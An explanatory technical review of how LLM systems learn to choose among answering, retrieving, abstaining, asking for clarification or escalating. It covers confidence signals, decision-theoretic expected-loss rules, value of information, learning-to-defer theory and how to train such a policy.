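# Learned policies that decide when a language model should answer, retrieve, abstain, clarify or escalate

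## The five actions, the signals and the policy between them

A large language model will write a fluent reply to almost any question, including many that it gets wrong. Developers therefore build systems around the model that can also look something up first, ask the user what they meant, pass the question to a stronger model or a person, or decline to answer. The rule that picks among these actions is called a policy. It takes a few numbers about one input, called signals, and returns one action. Some developers write the policy by hand, as a threshold on a confidence score. Others train a small model on records of past questions and how each action turned out.

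*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which shows how the right action depends on the situation. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. If the user has just been talking about the old cartoon and the model reliably produces Holloway's name, the system should answer. If the model has no firm record of either cast, the system should retrieve the information. If the model can name both actors but the user hasn't indicated which film they mean, the system should ask. A small model that mixes up the two casts might escalate the question to a larger one, and if the name is going into a royalty contract, a person should check it because a mistake could be expensive. If the user means a school production with no surviving programme, the system should abstain because nobody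 can supply the name.

### What each action remedies

Answering means returning the model's reply with no further step. Retrieving means fetching passages from a search engine or document store and adding them to the prompt before answering. Retrieval can supply knowledge the model lacks if it is written down somewhere the search can reach, but it does little for an algebra problem the model cannot solve.

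Clarifying remedies an ambiguous or incomplete request. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, gives the example of a scheduling assistant that must book a meeting in "Jack's usual slot". A stronger model would do no better than a weak one there, because the user knows the time but hasn't stated it.

Escalating is appropriate when the model can't answer a question but a more capable system or person could. Most of the literature calls this "deferring". Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, describe a medical system that receives a chest X-ray and can interpret it directly, retrieve earlier cases, defer to a specialist model or abstain, but they don't list asking a clarifying question as an option.

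A model should abstain when a question is unanswerable because it rests on a false premise or asks for a fact that nobody knows. It should also abstain when the other actions are unavailable or require too many resources. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer and counts ambiguity among the reasons for it, so its definition covers cases where a clarifying question would serve the user better. The survey also includes refusals of harmful requests. These depend on what the user asks for, not on whether the model would answer correctly, so signals of correctness are of little use in deciding when to refuse.

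Tang and colleagues argue that the choice of action depends on the model as well as on the ambiguity of the question. Researchers in this area loosely say that a model "knows" an answer if it produces that answer reliably. World ambiguity is the number of correct answers a question has, and model ambiguity is the number of those that the model knows. If a user asks who voiced Kaa in The Jungle Book, a model that knows both Holloway and Johansson can ask which film the user means, but a model that knows only the 2016 film can't offer a second reading. The distinction helps predict what a model can do, but it does less to protect the user. Someone who meant the cartoon would still get Johansson's name from the second model, and no signal from that model alone is likely to reveal the mistake, though retrieval might.

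Sun argues for keeping the policy separate from the model so that a developer can find the faulty part. In several failed scheduling runs with Llama 3 8B, the signal correctly showed that only the meeting's duration was missing, and the policy correctly chose to clarify. The component that writes the question then generated a question about the start time, which the user had already given. Restricting that component to the missing fields fixed the fault without changing the signal or the policy.

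The oldest of these policies have two actions. Decades before language models, Chow let a classifier reject an input, known as the reject option, and worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener developed this into selective classification, which measures how many errors remain at each rate of answering, and in 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks. Language models added a new source of evidence, the model's assessment of its own answer, which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied at scale in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Meanwhile, researchers developed separate decision rules for retrieval, deferral to experts and clarification. Jiang and colleagues treat most of these as one object, a map from inputs to actions.

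### How the signals are computed

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers have small products, so researchers often average the log probabilities instead. Both scores mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording, since a model with no doubt about the city may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sets a probability cut-off below which the model abstains. The cut-off is chosen on questions with known answers to minimise the total number of wrong answers given and right answers withheld.

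The model can also grade itself. Feng and colleagues ask it for the probability that its guess is correct and take the figure it writes, which is its stated confidence. P(True), the measure that Kadavath and colleagues proposed, puts the question and a proposed answer to the model, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" where stated confidence uses a written number. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute it from two logits, the raw scores for "True" and "False" as the next token:

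P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The probability of "True" is 0.5 when the logits for "True" and "False" are equal, and 0.88 when the logit for "True" is higher by 2. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, which is called P(IK), for "I know".

Sampling consistency needs no verdict from the model. The system puts the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts. If seven replies name Holloway and three name Johansson, the share in agreement is 0.7. Counting requires a way to recognise one answer in different words, and semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, supplies it. A small classifier compares the replies in pairs, and two replies go into the same group only if each implies the other. On a hand-labelled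 sample of 300 replies the classifier was right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and in 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational ones. With p_k as the share of replies in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

which is 0 when all ten replies agree, about 0.61 for the seven-three split and 2.30 when all ten differ.

This formula uses counts alone. The original version weights replies by their token probabilities, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that the two perform similarly. They also show that the grouping can count a difference in detail as uncertainty, as when replies that gave "1998" and replies that gave "1 October 1998" fell into separate groups. A more serious limit is that a model with a common misconception in its training data may repeat it in every sample,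 so that all the replies agree on a wrong answer.

A probe works from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical method. It runs the model over a question followed by a correct or an incorrect answer, records the activations at the last token in each layer, and fits a logistic regression per layer to tell the two cases apart. It then keeps the layer that does best on separate development questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares that position, near the end of the answer, with the last token of the question, before the model has generated any answer. The earlier position matters for a policy because the system can retrieve or escalate before generating an answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses such early probes to route mathematics problems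 among models.

Probes take little compute to run but more to train. To label each training question with a success rate, Lugoloobi and colleagues generated 50 answers per question from their smaller models and 5 from a larger one. Kossen and colleagues avoid the need for correct answers by training the probe to predict semantic entropy. The choice of label also limits which decisions a probe can support. *No Answer Needed* (2025) separates correctness from answerability, since a model can get an answerable question wrong. A low correctness score alone is therefore not enough to decide between escalating and abstaining.

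Retrieval agreement is measured by comparing an answer with the passages that a search returned. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) score it with AlignScore, a small model that rates how far a text supports a claim. They distinguish between whether the passages support an answer and whether the answer is true. An example from *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) illustrates the difference. Gemma2-9B was asked who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba and was given a passage that lists Trisha Yearwood among Reba McEntire's duet partners. It answered "Trisha Yearwood", but the right answer is Linda Davis.

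Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's own signal predicts how useful each passage will be. They run the model on one passage at a time, score the result as the average of correctness (0 or 1) and support from the passage (0 to 1), and train a small network to predict that score from the question and passage alone. The highest predicted score among five passages then serves as the confidence in the answer. All signals of this type exist only after a search, so they can inform the choice between answering and abstaining but not the first decision to retrieve, which has to rest on the other signals. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), always retrieving took almost twice as many search calls as retrieving only under uncertainty.

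None of these numbers separates ambiguity from ignorance. H is 0.61 whether ten replies split seven to three between Holloway and Johansson or between Holloway and an actor who was in neither film. In the first case the question is ambiguous, so the model should clarify. In the second its knowledge is shaky, so it should retrieve. Tang and colleagues built a test, CircleClar, for this problem. The model lists all plausible answers several times. For each candidate, it writes a version of the question that should have only that answer, then answers the new question repeatedly. If it keeps giving that candidate, the candidate counts as an answer the model knows. Having more than one such answer is a reason to clarify.

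| Signal | Extra work per question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | One short call | Text only |
| P(True) | One short call | Probabilities of "True" and "False" |
| Agreement share, semantic entropy | Typically 5 to 10 answers in place of one, plus a small classifier for semantic entropy | Text only, in the counting version |
| Probe score | Almost none | Activations |
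| Support from passages | A search, plus a small model over the passages | Text only |
| CircleClar | Several listing calls, then several more for each candidate answer | Text only |

The access requirements in the last column often determine which signals a developer can use. Companies that sell access to closed models usually withhold activations and sometimes token probabilities. GPT-4 offered neither when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, though they note that access had changed by publication. Feng and colleagues report probe results for two open models and none for ChatGPT. Wen and colleagues describe a partial workaround, which is to use an open model's token probabilities in place of the closed model's.

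### Two senses of "meta-learned"

Since each signal has its own blind spot, a policy does better to combine several, and here the word "meta-learned" causes confusion. In one sense it means stacking: a second learner takes the outputs of other estimators as its inputs. Probe score, entropy and P(True) go in, and a decision or a probability comes out. Fadeeva and colleagues come close to this with FRANQ, which computes

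P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported).

A different estimator supplies each part of the formula. If a claim has a 0.8 chance of being supported, and would be true with probability 0.9 if supported and 0.4 if not, its overall probability of being true is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The formula is fixed by hand and only the correction of its inputs is fitted to data, whereas a full stacker would also learn how to combine them.

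In the other sense, meta-learning means learning from many tasks how to handle a new one. Wen and colleagues have this sense in mind when they ask whether abstention could be a "meta-capability" that isn't confined to one task or domain. They cite conflicting evidence. One group trained models to decline questions outside their knowledge and argued that the skill does not depend on the task, while another found that such training transfers poorly to new domains and models.

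A policy meant for general use has to be meta-learned in both senses. A stacker trained only on trivia may learn to rely heavily on agreement between samples, which will mislead it on tasks where the language model makes the same mistake every time. Training on varied tasks does not help if the stacker's input signals carry no information about which action is best.

### Data splits and measures

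Fitting a policy takes data for three purposes, and using the same data for more than one inflates the results. Training data determine the learner's parameters. Calibration data correct its scores so that, of the answers marked 0.8, about 80% are right. Test data measure the finished policy and must not be used to build it. Terven and colleagues adapted a copy of the model to score candidate answers and select among them. They trained this selector on 2,000 TriviaQA questions with four candidates each, calibrated it on another 500 and tested it on 2,000 more. The calibration step replaces a score z with σ(αz + β) and fits only α and β. When α is above zero, the answers stay in the same order, so calibration changes which answers clear a fixed threshold but doesn't make the signal better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

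Where data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They split the data into, for example, five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until each fold has been the test set. Any step that learns from the data, even rescaling, must use only the training folds. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) fits both its scaling and its compression of the activations on the training folds alone. Choosing between methods can also leak information about the test data. Lugoloobi and colleagues sweep over layers, token positions and regularisation strengths, and the best of many combinations will look good partly by luck. Jiang and colleagues guard against this with nested cross-validation, in which an inner rotation picks the type of policy and an outer fold that played no part in the choice scores it once.

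Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. On TriviaQA, Terven and colleagues' selector had 30.9% coverage and 14.5% selective risk, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter on the original model's calibrated P(True). Per thousand questions, that is about 309 answers instead of 202, with about 45 wrong in both cases. Neither measure means much alone, because a system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined selective risk. Neither measure includes the burden of running a search or asking the user a question, so choosing among the five actions requires an explicit rule for weighing these burdens.

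AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, before anyone sets a threshold. It is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not measure calibration. A signal that gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but its probabilities are useless. Giving every answer the model's average accuracy produces a calibrated signal that cannot rank answers at all. A policy that compares expected costs needs a signal that is both calibrated and able to rank answers. Every AUROC should also be reported with a simple baseline, since prompt length alone reached 0.657 in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*.

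### New datasets and new task families

All these measures depend on where the test questions come from. A task family is a group of datasets that test the same kind of ability, such as factual recall, reading comprehension or mathematical reasoning. Terven and colleagues fitted their selector on TriviaQA and tested it, without refitting, on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The two datasets differ in source and phrasing but belong to the same family, because both test recall of short facts. Even within that family, the selector scored below a policy of always abstaining when it was moved to NQ-Open.

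Papers often describe such moves as generalisation to new tasks. Kossen and colleagues do so for transfers among the question-answering datasets TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD (general knowledge) and BioASQ (life sciences). Kadavath and colleagues went further in 2022, when they trained P(IK) on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, programming and story completion. An average can hide the difference between transfers within one kind of task and transfers to another. Farquhar and colleagues evaluate a probe-like baseline on each of five datasets after training it on one of the other four, and report the mean. Four of the datasets contain factual questions and the fifth, SVAMP, contains arithmetic word problems, so twelve of the twenty possible pairs of training and test set stay within factual questions and only eight cross between factual questions and arithmetic.

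## What theory says about the cheapest action

A signal can determine a decision only after the developer has assigned a loss to each outcome. For two actions, answering and abstaining, the decision rule follows from one line of algebra, and the rule for five actions extends it.

### Answer or abstain

Terven and colleagues score their system with a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering has the expected score

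p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t,

so the system should answer only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85, which means that one error wipes out more than five correct answers.

The average score over many questions at a fixed threshold t equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − t). It is positive only if the share of given answers that are correct is above t. At t = 0.85, a system that is right 80% of the time when it answers does worse than one that never answers. This is how Terven and colleagues' selector could score below always abstaining on NQ-Open.

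Other scoring schemes lead to the same threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives language models the rule in several wordings. One awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error. Another awards 1 point for a correct answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. At t = 0.75, the penalty in the first wording is 3 points. The preprint this wording came from gives the penalty as 2, which would lower the break-even probability to two-thirds.

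*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first published in 1991) gives the general form of the threshold as C/(C + B), where C is how much a wrong action loses, and B how much a right action gains, compared with holding back. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0.30 for abstaining and 0 for a correct answer, then C is 0.70 and B is 0.30, so the system should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, exceeds 0.70.

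### The lowest expected loss among five actions

With more actions, the system estimates an expected loss for each one and takes the lowest:

loss(a) = P(wrong after a) × cost of an error + harm(a) + price(a).

The loss includes computing, waiting and the user's or expert's time. It also includes harm that occurs even if the answer is right, such as sending a patient's details to an outside search engine. Abstaining has no error term, and its loss comes from leaving the user without an answer. Sun writes the same idea as a reward minus a weighted sum of penalties, and maximises it only over the actions available at that moment. For example, a system that has reached its turn limit can no longer ask for clarification.

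Suppose again that an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.30, with no separate harm. For each of two questions, a direct answer has a 0.60 chance of being correct. A good encyclopedia would answer the first question, but the second is ambiguous.

| Action | Price | First question: chance correct | First question: loss | Second question: chance correct | Second question: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
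| Answer | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Retrieve | 0.05 | 0.85 | **0.20** | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Clarify | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.90 | **0.20** |
| Escalate | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Abstain | – | – | 0.30 | – | 0.30 |

The system should retrieve for the first question and ask for clarification on the second. The model is equally confident on both, so a policy that uses only confidence must choose the same action for both. Abstaining gives the lowest average loss, 0.30, compared with 0.325 for retrieving or clarifying. Choosing the right action for each question would lower the average to 0.20, but the policy would also need a signal of ambiguity.

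The best action also depends on the stakes. If the first answer is a name for a royalty contract, an error might cost 3 and leaving the name blank might cost 1. Retrieval then has an expected cost of 3 × 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50 and escalation has an expected cost of 3 × 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.40, so the system should escalate, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

### Retrieval and clarification as purchases of information

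Retrieving and clarifying don't answer the question by themselves. They buy information, and decision theory has a measure of what information is worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to clarifying questions. The system holds a belief b, which gives a probability to each thing the user might want, and V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under that belief. A question q is worth

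VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible replies y, and b_y is the belief after reply y. The system asks the question with the highest value net of its cost, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value. Dong and colleagues get all the probabilities from the language model. It states how likely each intention is, predicts how a user with that intention would reply to a yes-no or multiple-choice question, and then restates its belief after each imagined reply.

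Suppose the user is equally likely to mean the 1967 or the 2016 *Jungle Book*, and the model knows both casts. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, V(b) is 0.5 before the model asks which film the user means and 1 after the user replies, so the question is worth 0.5. If a right answer is worth 10, the question is worth 5. If the burden on the user of being asked is 1, asking is worthwhile only in the second case. A fixed threshold on confidence or entropy would give the same decision in both cases, because the uncertainty is identical. Dong and colleagues include this difference in their tests, where a correct guess of an animal earns 1 and a correct diagnosis earns 10.

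Information that can't change the action has no value. Heckerman and colleagues show that a test with two possible results has no value if the probability stays on the same side of the threshold whichever result comes back. A system with a threshold of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.75 shouldn't run a search that could only move its confidence to 0.72 or 0.80. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a user's reply can also change what an assistant is permitted to do. An assistant that asks "Shall I book it?" may already be fairly sure of the user's wishes, but the reply can authorise a booking that the assistant could not otherwise make.

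The value of a search also depends on what the system can do with a bad result. The table gives retrieval a 0.85 chance of success on the first question and assumes that the system answers whatever it finds. Suppose the 0.85 is an average: in 80% of cases the search finds a clear passage and the answer is right with probability 0.95, and in the other 20% it finds nothing useful and that probability falls to 0.45. A system that must answer either way loses 0.15 from wrong answers and 0.05 for the search, or 0.20 in total. A system that can abstain after a failed search loses 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the option to abstain makes the search worth more. The same search may be worth nothing if a person is going to check every answer from scratch anyway.

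### Where a one-step rule goes wrong

Dong and colleagues' system uses a one-step lookahead rule, which values each question as if the system would act straight after the reply. The system can therefore stop asking questions too early, because two pieces of information may be worth requesting as a pair even when neither is worth requesting alone.

Suppose a small model can't name either *Jungle Book* cast without searching, and the user hasn't said which film they mean. The loss is still 1 for an error and 0.30 for abstaining. After a search alone, the model has two names and no way to choose between them, so say it would be right with probability 0.55. After a clarifying question alone, it has the film but not the actor's name, and would be right with probability 0.50. Both probabilities are below the 0.70 needed to justify answering, so the system would abstain after either step, and the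 step would only add to its loss. The one-step rule therefore abstains at once and loses 0.30. With both steps, the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.95, and the total expected loss is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20.

Heckerman and colleagues point out that the usual one-step procedure is inconsistent, because it assumes that the system will act after one observation but then lets it make another. Their partial remedy ranks the tests by net value. If no single test has positive net value, it calculates the net value of the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups has positive net value, the system runs the first test and repeats the calculation. In the *Jungle Book* case, this method would find the pair. It doesn't examine every sequence of tests, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests.

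There may be no efficient general method. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives exact, efficient algorithms for chains of variables, where each variable depends directly only on its neighbours. It also proves that for slightly richer structures the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than NP-complete problems. A policy with few actions and a limit of two or three steps can enumerate its plans, but comparing them still requires knowing how each result would change the chances of success.

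How much the one-step rule hurts performance in practice depends on the task. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of an expert system for congenital heart disease, in which looking only one step ahead did not significantly reduce diagnostic accuracy. The risk of poor performance is greatest when a question is both ambiguous and outside the model's knowledge.

An attempt to answer can also supply information. In one of Sun's tasks, the system has to find a person in a database from a partial description. Opening the wrong profile should make it less confident that it is on the right track, but also leaves one fewer candidate to check. A policy that counts a failed attempt only as a loss ignores the benefit of ruling out a candidate.

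Ordinary training can cause the same short-sightedness by undervaluing clarifying questions. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues note in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that developers tune chatbots on human ratings of single replies. A clarifying question helps only in the next turn, which the rater never sees, while a long guess may look helpful at once. The paper's classifier judged more than 23% of 600 sampled user queries to be missing information that a good reply would need.

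### Deferring to an expert

What escalation is worth depends on how good the expert is at this particular question. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule for a classifier that can hand a case to a person. The system loses 1 for any wrong final answer, whoever gives it. On input x it should defer when

max P(label | x) ≤ P(expert is correct | x).

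The left side is the chance that the classifier's best guess is right. The right side varies by input, so a fixed threshold on the classifier's confidence is safe only under special conditions. A system that assigns the same cost to deferral on every input reduces to Chow's reject option. When consulting the expert has a cost, deferring is better only if the expert's advantage exceeds that cost. In the table, the stronger model adds 0.35 to the chance of success on the first question and 0.05 on the second, at a cost of 0.25, so escalating is better than answering for the first question only.

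It is hard to learn this rule from data by directly minimising the number of wrong final answers. That number stays the same under small changes to the policy's parameters and then jumps when a decision flips, so a training algorithm can't use its slope to decide how to adjust them. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if the function that minimises it, out of all possible functions, makes the same decisions as the best rule for the original loss.

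Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more label. The network spreads a probability q over the ordinary labels and "defer", and the loss on one example is

−log q(true label) − [1 if the expert was correct, otherwise 0] × log q(defer).

If the expert is correct with probability e on inputs like this one, the loss is lowest when q(label) = P(label | x)/(1 + e) and q(defer) = e/(1 + e). Both have the same denominator, so the system defers when e is higher than the probability of the most likely label. Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. If e is 0.95, the outputs are 0.31 and 0.21 for the labels and 0.49 for deferring, so the system defers. If e is 0.55, they are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, so it predicts the first label.

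They also prove consistency for a more general loss, which suits a policy with five actions:

−Σ (c_max − c_a) log q(a),

where c_a is the cost of action a on this example and c_max is the cost of the dearest action. Cheaper actions get larger weights. Using the first question's losses as its costs, the weights are 0.05 for answering, 0.25 for retrieving, 0 for clarifying and 0.15 each for escalating and abstaining. At the minimum, retrieval gets the largest share of the probability, 0.42.

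Consistency holds only with unlimited data and unrestricted functions, and a small policy has neither. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), minimising a surrogate loss from this family over a restricted set of functions can fail to find a perfect rule even when the set contains one. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) prove bounds for restricted sets. For the logarithmic loss with n experts, the excess deferral loss is at most √2 × (n + 1) × √(excess surrogate loss), provided that no function outside the set would do better on the surrogate. With two experts, getting within 0.0001 of the lowest surrogate loss guarantees a deferral loss within about 0.042 of the best. Because of the square root, the guarantee is weak unless training gets very close to the minimum.

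Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their toy example, an expert handles the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier can draw only a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, one line has to serve both groups, and it fits neither. Joint training lets the classifier specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. Developers who can't retrain the language model don't get this benefit, so their policy has to rely on the model's existing strengths.

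### When confidence is enough

A cascade runs a small model first and calls a larger one only for some inputs. Most cascades decide using only the small model's confidence, and they often work well even though this ignores the larger model's strengths. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The best rule is to call the larger model when its chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than a set penalty for the call. Confidence gives the same trade-off between accuracy and number of calls if it ranks inputs in the same order as that difference does. This happens, for example, when the larger model is equally likely to be right on every input.

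The question a small model is least likely to get right is not always the one where a larger model would help most. For example, the small model's chances of answering three questions correctly might be 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, and the larger model's 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95. If only one question can go to the larger model, a confidence rule sends the first, which raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.05. Sending the second would raise it by 0.40.

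Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. The small model could recognise all the classes in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The larger model was trained on every dog picture but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, adding the larger model's confidence to the rule made little difference. At 4% and 2%, the larger model was a dog specialist. The rule that used only the small model's confidence still sent it pictures of other things, and a rule that used both models' confidence was clearly more accurate.

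Noisy labels cause a similar failure. If the recorded answers for some inputs are random, both models do no better than chance on them, and a confidence rule uses up its budget on those inputs without improving accuracy. Questions that nobody can answer pose the same problem for a language model system.

A cascade saves no computation if it has to run the larger model to decide whether to use it. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the difference between the two models from the first model's output probabilities. This beat the confidence rule in the specialist and noisy-label tests. But if the second model's errors can't be predicted from the first model's outputs, the network can only learn their average, and the rule becomes the confidence rule again. The network can also overfit, as one with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did when the specialist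 was trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures.

### Choosing the expert's information as well

Deferral theory usually treats the expert's information as fixed, and the list of five actions treats retrieving and escalating as separate choices. But a system could do both, by retrieving passages and giving them to the stronger model. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this joint choice. The policy picks an expert and a source of advice, or no advice, before it sees what the source contains. It incurs a penalty for each expert or source it uses.

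The best rule first finds the source that gives each expert the lowest total of expected error and fee, then chooses the expert with the lowest total. The order matters because the same passages may correct one model's mistakes and do nothing for another, so an expert that looks worse without help can be the right choice with it.

A natural way to train such a policy is to multiply a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice. Montreuil and colleagues show that this can be inconsistent. Suppose the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, training favors the expert with the lowest 2√(uv), where u and v are its two costs. That gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the policy picks the second. The first expert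 scores worse because its score includes the high cost of using advice, even though the best choice doesn't use it.

Scoring every pair of expert and source as a separate action restores consistency, but the estimates become noisy when the training records contain only some of the sources. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each pair's error relative to a reference expert whose result is known on every record. If the reference fails with probability 0.2, and a pair errs with probability 0.1 when the reference succeeds and 0.6 when it fails, the pair's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The policy then adds the fees and picks the pair with the lowest total.

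The experiment tested the method on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, with three models as experts and four ways of retrieving passages. At one setting of the fees, the mean loss was 0.576, against 0.584 when each pair of model and retrieval method was a separate action. The difference is small, comes from four training runs, and was measured on development data that also helped to choose the method's settings. This gain is therefore less certain than the proof that the product loss can fail.

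### Known costs, correct probabilities and a stable distribution

All these rules assume the costs are known. A developer can look up the price of a search, but the 0.10 for a clarifying question is a guess about someone's patience. Herlihy and colleagues estimate the effort of reading a reply from its length, which ignores how annoying a needless question may be. A developer who doesn't know the exact cost can still check how high it could go before the best action changes. In the worked example, clarifying the second question remains the best action until the cost of clarifying exceeds 0.20.

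The rules also need correct probabilities, which a scoring rule can't supply. Terven and colleagues stress that their rule rewards a model for answering at the right times but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of success. Choosing among five actions requires more estimates, because the policy needs the chance of success after each one, including searches it hasn't run and questions it hasn't asked. If every estimated loss is within ε of the truth, the chosen action's expected loss is at most 2ε above that of the best action. The best action leads by 0.10 on both questions in the table, so the policy still chooses it if every estimate is accurate to within 0.05.

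The proofs also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Jitkrittum and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by training image classifiers on 500 pictures of some classes and 50 of others, then testing on equal numbers of each. The larger model did better on the rare classes, and the confidence rule failed to pass on many inputs that it should have. In a language model system, the distribution can shift even if users keep asking the same questions. Replacing the search index or the larger model changes the chance that retrieving or escalating will succeed, but not the small model's confidence.

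## How the policy is trained, step by step

The expected-loss rule needs an estimate of what each action will lose on the question at hand. A developer gets these estimates by running every action on a set of past questions and fitting a small model to the results:

1. Collect questions from several task families, along with a way to mark answers right or wrong.
2. Run every action on every question and record the loss. This fills the loss matrix, which has a row for each question and a column for each action.
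3. Compute the signals for each question, using only information that the system will have before it acts.
4. Divide the questions into folds. Train the probe on all folds but one, use it to score the questions in the remaining fold, and rotate until every question has a score from a probe that did not train on it.
5. Put the signals on a common scale, fill in missing values and mark where they were missing.
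6. Fit a small model that predicts each action's loss from the signals.
7. Have the policy choose the available action with the lowest predicted loss.
8. Freeze the probe, the scaling, the fitted model and the costs before testing.

### Filling the loss matrix

Jiang and colleagues compute each entry as

loss = w_c × (1 if the result is wrong, otherwise 0) + w_h × harm + w_k × operating cost,

where harm runs from 0 to 1 and the developer sets the three weights. If w_h and w_k are both zero, abstaining loses as much as a wrong answer, so the policy gains nothing by abstaining. A developer can avoid this by entering the burden of an unanswered question as harm and giving it a value between 0 and 1.

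The rows below use the penalties from the earlier examples: 1 for an error, 0.30 for abstaining, 0.05 for a search, 0.10 for a clarifying question and 0.25 for escalating.

| Question | Answer | Retrieve | Clarify | Escalate | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model reliably gets right | **0** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| An obscure fact that a search finds | 1 | **0.05** | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
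| The *Jungle Book* snake, where the user means the cartoon and the system assumes the 2016 film | 1 | 1.05 | **0.10** | 1.25 | 0.30 |

Each entry records a single outcome. The fitted model estimates expected losses by averaging these outcomes over similar questions. If retrieval succeeds on 85 of 100 questions with similar signals, its average loss on them is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

### Labels for clarifying and escalating

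Filling in the clarify column requires a user's reply, which most question datasets don't contain, but a developer can simulate one. For each ambiguous question, the developer picks an intended reading and gives it to a second language model, which replies to the clarifying question in the user's place. The system then answers with that reply in its prompt, and a grader marks the answer against the intended reading. The second model should not be given the correct answer, because its reply might reveal it.

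The grader has to score every column against the same intended reading of the question. Suppose half of the people who ask about the *Jungle Book* snake mean the cartoon, and the model always names Scarlett Johansson. Its direct answers then have an average loss of 0.50. A grader that accepts either actor would record a loss of 0, so asking for clarification, with its loss of 0.10, would look worse than answering, and the policy would never learn to ask.

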